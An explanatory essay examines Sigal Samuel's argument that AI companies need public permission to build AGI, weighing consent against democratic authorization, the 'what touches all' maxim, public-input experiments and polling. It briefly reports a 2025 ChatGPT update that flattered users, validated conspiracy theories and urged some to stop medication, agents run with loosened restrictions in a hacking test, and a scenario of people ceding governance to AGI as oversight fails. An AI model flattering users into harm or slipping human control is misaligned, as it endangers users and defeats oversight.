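# Sigal Samuel's Argument That AI Companies Need Public Permission to Build AGI

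## The essay and the structure of its argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build one. In October 2024, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox, an American news site, that they should not do so without the public's agreement. Her essay was titled "AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?"

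Samuel is a senior reporter for Future Perfect, the section of Vox that looks for the most effective ways to do good. She was previously religion editor at the Atlantic, which may explain why she so readily notices theology in how technology executives talk. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) also uses religious language, describing the companies as driving toward "god-like AI" even if that is not their explicit aim.

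### What the builders had said

The essay begins with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Samuel quotes him calling his product "magic intelligence in the sky", saying that AGI will break capitalism, and naming it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Together the quotes sound like a single announcement, but Altman made the remarks on three separate occasions over eight years. The first comes from a Financial Times interview of November 2023, and Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* reported it that month. The second comes from a Forbes interview earlier in 2023, in which Altman said he could imagine ways that AGI breaks capitalism, a milder claim than predicting that it will. The third comes from a blog post about "superhuman machine intelligence" that he wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed.

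Samuel also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had asked how much permission AI developers need from society before they irrevocably change it. The essay in effect answers his question.

Other insiders had felt the same discomfort. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that if he weren't part of the project, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me". The philosopher Émile P. Torres uses the line against him in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 Truthdig article whose argument about the lack of consent is close to Samuel's. *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* quotes Jeff Wu, an OpenAI engineer who found it "kind of deeply unfair" that a group of people could build AI and take everyone's jobs.

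Clark later had to answer his own question in a 2026 interview. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed out that the United States does not let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why it should let them build something their own executives compare to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories and what to do with their products. His reply changes the question, because it gives the public a say over the factory's output but treats the factory as already built.

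### The argument in steps

Samuel does not number her premises, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. AGI, as its builders describe it, would transform or endanger everyone.
2. What touches all should be decided by all.
3. The public has not agreed to AGI.
4. The public is competent to judge the direction AI should take, if not the technical detail.
5. Societies can limit the development of a technology.

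So companies should not go on building AGI without public permission.

The first three form the main argument. The last two are meant to rule out excuses, and most of the essay does this by replying to three objections that Samuel says she keeps encountering.

Under the heading *Objection 1: “Our use is our consent”* (2024), Samuel responds to people who deny premise 3. They argue that the public has clearly consented, because ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months. She answers that consent normally means informed consent, and that people often use a technology because they fear falling behind without it. She keeps an account on X, for example, only because journalists are expected to have one. She adds that even if using a chatbot counted as consenting to the chatbot, it would not count as consenting to AGI.

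The second objection, that the public is too ignorant to tell innovators how to innovate, challenges premise 4. It is associated with Henry Ford's supposed remark that customers would have asked him for faster horses. Samuel replies that nobody wants voters to write the technical rules. She quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the nonprofit AI Policy Institute and thinks voters are the right people to ask about the direction society should take. The third objection is that nobody can curtail innovation, which would make premise 5 false. She calls this a myth and cites human cloning, among other things that people could have pursued but mostly didn't.

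None of these objections challenges premises 1 and 2. Samuel's argument depends most on these two premises, but she defends them the least. She takes the first from the companies and the second from a Roman proverb, which she quotes near the end.

The conclusion also shifts somewhat. According to the title, AI companies need the public's permission, but in her reply to the second objection Samuel says only that it is wrong to ignore the public's general wishes on matters such as whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all. This is a weaker demand, because a company could take note of what people want and keep building, but it could not do so in good conscience if it had been refused permission. The stronger demand is the one to test, because "decided by all" commits her to it.

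### Transform, or endanger?

The "or" in premise 1 creates a difficulty. The printing press, the telegraph, electricity and the internet all transformed the lives of nearly everyone, and a few individuals introduced them without asking. Samuel grants this and offers some reasons why society allowed it, such as the difficulty of consulting anybody before mass communication existed. But she distinguishes those inventions from AGI on a different ground, that they never threatened to wipe out humanity or make it "subservient to a different species". She then refers to the few technologies that "meet that bar".

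Samuel's argument depends on AGI posing a very large danger. On her own account, upheaval alone is not enough to require public permission, because by that standard the telegraph would have needed a vote.

Whether AGI meets the bar depends on how it is defined. Gizmodo gives OpenAI's definition as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That describes an upheaval in the labour market, possibly a brutal one, but doesn't by itself imply anything about extinction. The species-level threat is more naturally associated with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Samuel moves between the two. She describes AGI as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans, but by her last sentence she is writing about "superintelligent AI".

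Samuel is not alone in defining AGI loosely. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* observes that the best-funded organisations in the field have no agreed definition of their goal. In 2023, OpenAI let its own board, then six people, decide when the company had reached AGI, which is significant for Samuel's argument that too few people are deciding whether to build it.

Samuel's argument, as she gives it, slides from AGI to superintelligence, so it depends on the further claim that the first will quickly lead to the second. The labs argue that it will, because their models will program better versions of themselves.

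### What if AGI isn't coming?

Many people were skeptical of AGI when Samuel wrote her essay. Fortune (2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, attributed talk of AI's supremacy over humans to a "very religious" fascination. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the revival of the term AGI to companies that adopted it in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

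The computer scientist Cal Newport stated the doubt most bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, in September 2026. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, and that nobody knows how to do it or whether it is possible. He argues that enlarging language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, won't be nearly enough, and he regards the idea of self-improving models as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

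By December 2026 that position was harder to hold than in 2024. The leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and by Newport's own account millions of software developers were using agents built on language models every day. None of this is superintelligence, so he could still be right about that. His argument is much weaker against AGI as OpenAI defines it, in economic terms.

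Even if he is right, Samuel's argument might survive, because premise 1 includes the qualifier "as its builders describe it". A company that tells investors it will remake the economy, and tells everyone else that it might end the human race, is in a weak position to reply that the project is nobody else's business because it will probably fail. Torres similarly notes in Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* that the companies' own leaders say everyone might die, and argues that a reader can object to the project without believing them.

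This argument works well against people who have made such claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that AI forces a rethinking of five areas of policy, among them taxation, geopolitics and the balance of power between state and society, so he can hardly say that AI leaves most people untouched. The argument does not work against Mensch, who never promised a god. Another problem is that if a company owes the public a say because of what it has announced, it can escape the obligation by announcing less while continuing the same training runs.

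Premise 1 would be stronger without the builders' descriptions, as the claim that AGI has a serious chance of endangering everyone. Regulators require a reactor to be licensed without proof that it will melt down. Supporting this version of the premise takes evidence about what AI can do, and there was far more of that evidence in late 2026 than when Samuel wrote.

Newport's conclusion suggests what remains of the argument without superintelligence. He still wants someone to intervene against the labs. His main example is the attack in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI gave its software agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly contained environment, all to make progress on a hacking test. He blames the belief that humanity's fate depends on winning a race. But he asks for useful products and ordinary research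 safety, and a regulator could impose both without asking the public whether AGI should exist.

James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is a doubter whose position is closer to Samuel's. He thinks choices about funding and attention manufacture the sense that AGI is inevitable. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he complains that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so concede the future to a small group of technologists. He can share Samuel's conclusion without sharing her fear, but he can't use her reason for treating AI differently from the telegraph.

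### Narrow AI and the copy-editing problem

Samuel's reply to the first objection depends on separating AGI from narrow AI, which she defines as a system "purpose-built for a specific task". She likes narrow AI a good deal and doesn't oppose AI in general. Her examples of narrow AI are translation, free copy editing, writing computer code from plain English, helping people understand disease, and predicting protein shapes, which had just won a Nobel Prize.

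The protein example fits because AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system behind that prize, does one job. Newport similarly says that protein research, game-playing and self-driving cars have very little to do with language models.

Copy-editing and coding don't fit, because people get them from ChatGPT and Claude, and nobody built either system specifically for copy-editing. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reports that Altman remembers the first time he saw GPT-4 write complex computer code, which OpenAI had not explicitly designed it to do. In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), Clark likewise attributes surprising abilities such as automated coding to sheer growth in computing power. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) calls ChatGPT "only a prototype" on the way to AGI. If so, the free copy-editing that Samuel welcomes is a by-product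 of the AGI project she opposes.

Coding is the more troublesome of the two because AI coding tools, which Samuel lists among the things she welcomes, are speeding up work at Anthropic, one of the companies she wants to stop and seek permission. Clark said in the same interview that Anthropic's engineers now write about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2024.

The public could accept one kind of AI and refuse the other if the line were drawn between specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, and general-purpose models, such as chatbots. That rule is clear, but it would take away the products that made AI popular, and Samuel plainly doesn't want that.

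The better option is to separate a finished model from the effort to build a much more capable one. A town can value its power station and still vote against a second reactor. Samuel's wording allows for this distinction, since she says that people who consent to a particular system have not thereby consented to "the bigger project of building AGI". Her argument survives, but the distinction is now a matter of degree. Somebody has to decide how capable is too capable, and a person who tells a pollster that they don't want AGI has not said where to stop. Subscriptions to current models also help pay for more capable ones. That doesn't make customers supporters of the project, but it does make their refusal hard to act on.

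### Before and after 2024

Most of premise 3 comes from Samuel's earlier article, "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you'" (2023). It started from a poll in which, according to Best of AI, 63 percent of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In the passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”*, Samuel sets out what enthusiasts promise, including cures for diseases, cleaner energy and a lead over China. She argues that Americans doubt these benefits justify the downsides because social media made them distrust technology executives. The 2024 essay added the claim that the public's unwillingness ought to count.

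Samuel took a different approach in her December 2025 article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, which retells a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his fellow sages on a legal question and calls up miracles to prove himself right. A carob tree uproots itself, a stream runs backward, and a voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overrules Eliezer. Samuel asks whether anyone should want an AI god even if its makers could align it perfectly, that is, make it reliably good. She worries that such a machine would displace human choice and that human life would lose its meaning.

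This strengthens premise 1 where it was weakest. The 2024 essay relied on catastrophe, so a company that could make AGI safe would have had a reply. Now everybody has something to lose even if nothing goes wrong. But the claim is more speculative, because it assumes, as some AI researchers hypothesize, that people would hand their major decisions to AGI or feel compelled to defer to it.

Samuel's 2025 argument is also in tension with her 2024 essay, which was concerned with who decides. If the public had knowingly voted for an AI god, she would have had the permission she asked for and no further objection. By 2025 she had raised an objection that no vote could settle. Eliezer lost because a majority went against the voice from heaven, and it is unclear from the story what Yoshua would have done if the majority had voted to obey the voice from then on.

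## What would count as public permission

The objection that using AI amounts to consenting to it is stronger than it was in 2024, because more than a billion people now use AI. Samuel's three replies in *Objection 1* vary widely in quality.

### Does using AI mean agreeing to it?

Samuel's first point is that people lack information. She asks how many know that generative AI takes so much energy that Google and Microsoft are going back on their climate pledges. This is an odd example, because a person can consent to using a product without knowing how much energy it takes. Informed consent, as doctors use the term, depends on knowing what a procedure might do to you. The builders' own statements that AGI might kill everyone would have been a better example, since nobody has to read them before using a chatbot.

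If ignorance discredits the users, whether it also discredits the people who tell pollsters they don't want AGI depends on whether permission works like individual consent or like a vote. With individual consent, an uninformed refusal normally still stands. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who agreed without understanding, and normally may not operate on one who refused without understanding. In a vote, a badly informed no counts exactly as much as a badly informed yes, so it is fair to object to both on the grounds of ignorance.

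Samuel treats the fear of falling behind as a kind of coercion. She cites a survey in which many young people wished nobody had invented social media but felt pressure to be on it. Coercion normally requires someone to make a threat. A manager who tells staff to use AI or find another job comes close. A copywriter who starts using Claude because a colleague produces twice as much with it is under pressure, but nobody has threatened her. People learn spreadsheets and English for the same reason. If this kind of pressure were coercion, hardly any choice about work would be free.

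Samuel's argument doesn't depend on the word, though. When the front row at a concert stands up, the rows behind stand too, until everyone is standing. Each person would rather stand than look at somebody's back, but they might all have preferred that everyone stay seated. The young people in the survey were in that position, and many of the billion users may be too. Their use shows what they want once everybody else has the technology, but not that they are glad it exists.

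Her last reply, that using a tool is not agreeing to AGI, is the best of the three, although she has trouble saying where the tools stop and AGI begins. The objection also accounts for too few people. Even if a billion users had knowingly agreed to AGI and its risks, the world's other seven billion or so people would not have.

The number of users does count against the claim, common among critics of AI, that nobody is asking for this technology. The blogger Andy Masley objects to that slogan in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, pointing out that chatbots are consistently the most downloaded apps and that about a quarter of Americans say they use one daily. A government that banned chatbots would take away something that a great many people chose and value.

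### Consent and authorization

Samuel answers this objection by writing about consent and the next by writing about "democratic input", as though they were the same thing. Informed consent requires that each person understand the proposal and be free to refuse it, and a refusal protects the person who makes it. Democratic authorization is approval by a collective procedure, such as an election or a law, and it also binds the people who voted against it.

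Suppose a company plans a project with a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth (the figure is invented). All 100 million people in its home country vote, and 60% approve.

If the company needs informed consent, it has to stop, because 40 million people have refused and it can't confine the risk to the 60 million who accepted. A better campaign wouldn't help, since even 99.9% approval would leave 100,000 refusals. If the company needs democratic authorization, the 40 million have lost a fair vote. They can campaign to reverse it, but meanwhile they bear the risk along with everyone else, much as pacifists have to live with the wars their parliaments declare.

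By either standard, the vote doesn't count as permission from the 7.9 billion people in other countries, because they neither consented nor had a vote. Yet they make up nearly all of the people at risk, while the voters who approved make up 0.75%. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million deaths in expectation: 395 million abroad, 3 million among the voters who approved and 2 million among those who objected.

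A rule that lets any one person stop a project would stop almost every public undertaking, even though these numbers make consent look like the right standard. If the project would also cure most cancers, one person who blocked it would be deciding for everybody too.

A middle position is that majorities may bind dissenters on some matters but not all. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) argues that the reasons for counting votes at all also limit what a majority may do. It may not take people's lives without due process, and it may not bind future electorates, who have the same claim to govern themselves. He also thinks that major decisions, such as constitutional amendments, can require more than a simple majority. A 60% vote to accept a 5% risk of extinction appears to break both of his limits, since it would risk the minority's lives, and extinction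 would leave no future electorate. But Goodin gives no threshold above which imposing a risk of death counts as taking a life, and democracies do expose their citizens to some deadly risks, from motorways to nuclear deterrence.

### What touches all

Samuel's Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all", could support either standard. The canon lawyer Orazio Condorelli (2013), in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, traces it to a law about guardians in the Code of Justinian, the sixth-century collection of Roman law. Guardians who jointly managed a child's estate could end the arrangement only if every one of them agreed, because what touches all alike must be approved by all. "All" meant the guardians, and the child who owned the estate had no say.

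In the late twelfth century, church lawyers took the phrase from this setting and applied it to disputes about whom a bishop had to consult. Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to parliament, adding that common dangers should be met with remedies devised together. Pope Boniface VIII included it among the legal maxims in a collection of church law in 1298. It also became a standard argument against taxes that nobody had agreed to.

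If everyone had to approve, no parliament could have raised any taxes. Medieval jurists dealt with this by separating what several people share as individuals from what they share as a body. Co-owners who want to grant a right of way across their field must all agree, since each has a right at stake. A cathedral chapter can settle its own business by majority vote, provided it has summoned all its members. The canonist Giovanni d'Andrea applied the distinction to celibacy, arguing that a pope could demand it of future acolytes but not of existing ones, who already had the right to marry.

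Samuel could have used this distinction. A majority can decide whether AI companies must publish their safety tests, because that is like the chapter's business. Whether a company may take a 5% risk of killing you is much more like the field.

Political theorists call the modern version of this maxim the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray define it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit, but others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no democratic way to object, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. If an AI company's home government declined to intervene, people in other countries would be in much the same position.

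Robert Dahl, the political scientist who made the principle famous, thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. But according to Fung and Gray, he immediately raised doubts about it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that some decisions belong to a person by right, and that other people's stake in them, however large, doesn't give them a share. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will matter enormously to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should put it to a vote. Similarly, a great conductor's musicians don't get a vote on whether he may retire, even though they will probably end up in worse jobs. An AI company could argue that it owns its computers and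 hires willing engineers, and that everyone else is in the position of the suitors.

Goodin supports the principle, but his version of it creates a different problem for Samuel. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the outcome depends on who gets to vote. To escape this circle, he argues, the vote must go to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal and adds that including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and make no difference to the result. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that no other reading is coherent but argues that this one defeats the principle's purpose, which was to work out who belongs in which electorate.

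A worldwide electorate is less absurd for AGI than for parking in Minneapolis, because AGI would affect everyone if its builders are right. But if everyone should have a say in everything, the principle can't explain why AGI needs permission when the telegraph didn't, a contrast Samuel's argument depends on.

She can answer this objection by relying on danger instead of mere effects. The woman who turns down a suitor takes nothing that belongs to him, whereas a company that runs a 5% risk of killing him threatens his life, which plainly does. Nozick would have had to take this seriously, because he counted physical harm as a violation of rights and devoted a chapter of the same book to how much risk of it people may impose on each other. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the principle in a similar way, by tying the right to be included to people's essential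 interests in self-development and self-determination, both of which require staying alive.

This reply succeeds, but it brings the 40 million back into the argument. If imposing the risk is wrong because it violates each person's rights, then the company needs each person's permission, and it can't get permission from eight billion people. Public authorities usually solve this problem by setting a level of risk that everyone must tolerate, as they do for traffic and air pollution. People can accept that level because they had some part in setting it and they benefit from the activity. Democratic authorization then substitutes for consent that is impossible to get, and it is a much better substitute when the risks are small and evenly spread than when they include extinction.

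### A green light

The closest academic counterpart to Samuel's essay, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal 2024), came out eight months earlier. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote it with Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Harvard's Ash Center published a version as *AGI and Democracy*. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They complain that public debate has been only about "guardrails", rules to limit the harm AI does, and they want a democratic "greenlight" as well, an explicit decision that the public wants AGI.

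Requiring a green light differs from setting guardrails when a legislature is deadlocked. With guardrails alone, a company may build AGI unless the law stops it, but if it needs a green light, it can't proceed until it gets one. This distinction matters for another argument that the public has already agreed, which is that elected governments could have banned AGI and chose not to. Not banning something is a sensible way to permit a new kind of shoe, but governments don't treat it as permission to open a nuclear power station.

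Lazar and Pascal worry less about extinction than Samuel does. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the median human across cognitive tasks, and they argue that even a safe AGI would threaten democracy. It would be better than most people at governing, so people would hand it that work, then let it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually let it set their priorities. They don't think human oversight would prevent this, because decades of experience with automation suggest that people fail to use the controls designers give them.

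If they are right, public permission might not be enough. Goodin borrows John Stuart Mill's argument against selling yourself into slavery, which is that the reasons for respecting people's choices don't apply to a choice to give up all later ones. Samuel's Talmud article left open whether a majority could vote to obey the voice from heaven from then on. By Goodin's reasoning it could not, and an electorate could not hand itself over to AGI either.

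Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for private companies to pursue something so transformative on their own. Masley's essay suggests why this isn't self-evident. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims ask to buy land for a mosque, but most voters believe Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell, so the mosque never gets built. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, because the majority imposes its own idea of a good life on everyone. He prefers pluralist democracy, in which people control how they are governed but can't vote to abolish each other's way of life. He thinks a product should obviously be allowed to exist even if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care.

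Masley doesn't aim any of this at Samuel, and he agrees with her about extinction. He thinks people should have democratic control over such risks, just as they should over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. But he also thinks people too easily convince themselves that something they dislike is an attack on them, and he suspects that this explains much of the campaign against data centres. Someone therefore has to show that AGI is more like a nuclear weapon than like a mosque that the neighbours merely dislike, and a vote can't show that.

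Samuel's later worry, that an AI god would drain human life of meaning, is closer to the mosque example. People who would welcome an AI god have a different idea of the good life, and Masley warns against outvoting people for that reason. Her best answer is probably that nobody could ignore an AI god the way they could ignore a mosque next door.

### Asked about the wrong thing

Torres writes in Truthdig that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. That seems fair, but both companies did ask people how chatbots should behave.

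In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, to propose principles for a chatbot. Researchers trained a model on the resulting "public constitution" and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the two documents overlapped by roughly 50%, and that the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed as well on language and reasoning. This is some evidence against Masley's prediction that more representative models would mostly be "more wrong or hateful". However, he has in mind the public's opinions on particular subjects such as evolution, and the participants were writing general principles.

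OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams to test ways of finding out how the public wants AI to behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, points out that the results were purely advisory and that the call for proposals took AI for granted as a permanent part of society. It also criticises the Anthropic exercise, where participants' suggestions included "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for not giving people enough background.

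Neither project let participants answer that the company should stop. Lazar and Pascal point out that, in general, a company that accepts input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use a ladder that the planner Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They place most AI development no higher than "informing" or "consultation", both of which Arnstein counted as tokenism.

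A company may not accept even consultation. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the outside ethics board that Google set up after two years of work. The board could not block anything. By Suleyman's account, it fell apart in about a week, after a campaign against one conservative member, and the company concluded that such boards were a waste of time.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, wrote his criticism after Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. He admires the document but notes that it doesn't mention the 2023 experiment. He mainly argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorization, because publishing your reasons doesn't make you answerable to the people your decisions govern. He adds that the constitution doesn't cover Claude models built for specialised uses, including some for the military. When the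 Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract to refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri thinks such questions shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

He is right about authorization, but the 2023 experiment wouldn't have provided it. A thousand Americans can't authorize a product that people use all over the world. The lower bias shows that they chose good principles, not that they had the authority to choose them.

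### Forms that permission could take

A public that did want to give or refuse permission would have several ways to do it.

| Form | Who decides | People in other countries | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | Elected representatives | No say | Repeal the law |
| Referendum | Voters | No say | Hold another vote |
| Citizens' assembly | A sample of residents, drawn by lot | A say only if the assembly is international | Convene another, if the first had any power |
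| Treaty | Governments | A say through governments that join | Leave or renegotiate |
| Licence with an expiry date | A regulator or legislature | No say | Let it lapse |

Legislation is the easiest of these to defend, because voters can remove the people who pass it and a law can set precise technical thresholds. A referendum gives a clearer mandate, but its question has to be short, and a vote on "Should AGI exist?" wouldn't specify which training runs a company must cancel.

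One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* favours citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts and then set limits. It would use referendums only to ratify what the assemblies produce. Its best example is Ireland, where assemblies helped to break long political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. In both cases the assembly made recommendations, and voters then gave permission in a referendum.

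Of the forms in the table, only a treaty or an international assembly could give the 7.9 billion any say. One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which citizens would set the red lines and a technical body would turn them into standards. It says the scheme could work without autocracies such as China, provided the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips cooperate. Going ahead without them may be good strategy, but it would leave more than a billion people with no say in a decision that could kill them. An ordinary treaty could include China, though China's government would be signing for people who can't vote it out.

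Permission also has to last. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the consent of the governed is ongoing and that people must be able to revoke it. They criticise work on democratic AI for concentrating on the period before release, and propose a system for collecting and combining users' reports of harm. Their opening example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. People complained loudly online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

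A company can reverse a chatbot update in a week because the old version still exists and nothing irreversible has happened. Both conditions might fail for a system more capable than its makers. For AGI, the public would therefore have to be able to refuse before each large increase in capability, while refusing could still make a difference.

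## What the polls show and whether the public can judge

No country has held a vote on AGI, so Samuel relies on opinion polls. She writes that polling shows "most Americans do not want AGI", but gives no figures. She probably meant the poll in her 2023 article, in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

### Where the 63% came from

The figure appears to come from an online survey of 1,118 American voters that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023. According to the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73% of those voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harm their technology causes, and 67% wanted to restrict the models' power. When asked which threats to focus on, 46% preferred powerful unknown ones and 22% preferred weaker known ones.

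Daniel Colson, whom Samuel cites in arguing that voters should be consulted, founded and runs the institute. In its press release, the institute says its mission is to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers into acting. That mission is a good reason to examine the wording of the poll questions closely, but not to think YouGov miscounted the answers.

The poll wording doesn't match Samuel's claim, because voters gave their views on superintelligence and the aims of regulation, not on AGI or whether companies need permission to build it. A voter could accept an AI that does most office work and still want a law against any AI far smarter than people.

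Two other surveys asked questions closer to her claim and got very different results. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. AI Impacts, a research group, records 31% in favour of developing them and 27% against. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, found that 62.9% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed minds, but the questions differ too much to measure its effect.

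### Never, or not yet?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for a survey that treats AGI and superintelligence separately. In the survey, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 American adults first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

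The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% of respondents said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% said nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. On superhuman AI, 30% said never and about 34% said not until it is safe. The paper highlights the combined 64% for superhuman AI.

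Samuel's premise is that the public hasn't agreed to AGI, and people who answer "not until it's safe" haven't agreed to it either. The survey would contradict a stronger claim, that most Americans want AGI never to exist, because only about one in six said so.

The survey makes caution easy to choose, because respondents give up nothing by saying they would wait for proof of safety, whereas actually waiting might set medical progress back by years. Respondents also read in the description of superhuman AI that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within weeks or months. But they rated the benefits as well as the risks, and 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

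Two polls from 2026 show how much people's answers depend on the options they are given. On 10 and 11 June, 1,007 likely voters from online panels chose between pairs of policies for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of AI development.

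| Poll | What people could choose | Support for a ban or halt |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Whether to ban AGI smarter than humans | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI never, not until safe, or on easier terms | 30% for never |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
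| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Many people who back a ban in a yes-or-no question probably want some action and would accept less than a ban. In Quinnipiac's poll, the most popular choice was to slow down, at 47%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

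That doesn't settle what people think about superintelligence. The ban in the June survey would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so 82% is probably too high. But the mandatory standards also included safeguards against AI evading human control. If no company could meet that requirement for superintelligence, the 66% who chose the standards would in effect have chosen to ban it.

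### Do different pollsters agree?

In a University of Pennsylvania survey, most adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults gave this answer in February and March, and 68% of 1,320 did in June and July. The increase was not statistically significant.

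In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026. Of these, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Caridi-Doyle, a researcher at RAND, also found very strong support among 2,000 adults for oversight of the most powerful systems. None of these organisations is an AI-safety campaign group.

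Majorities in both parties support government action on AI. Among Republicans, 58% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, 59% told Quinnipiac that it wasn't doing enough, and 57% told Rutgers they wanted strict regulation. The share of Democrats who gave the same answers was higher in each poll, ranging from 62% to 88%.

The parties also agree about prohibition, but this doesn't help Samuel's argument, because between 64% and 69% of each party preferred standards to a ban in the June survey. Support for a conditional ban, which would require companies to show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it, was 83% in one party and 84% in the other.

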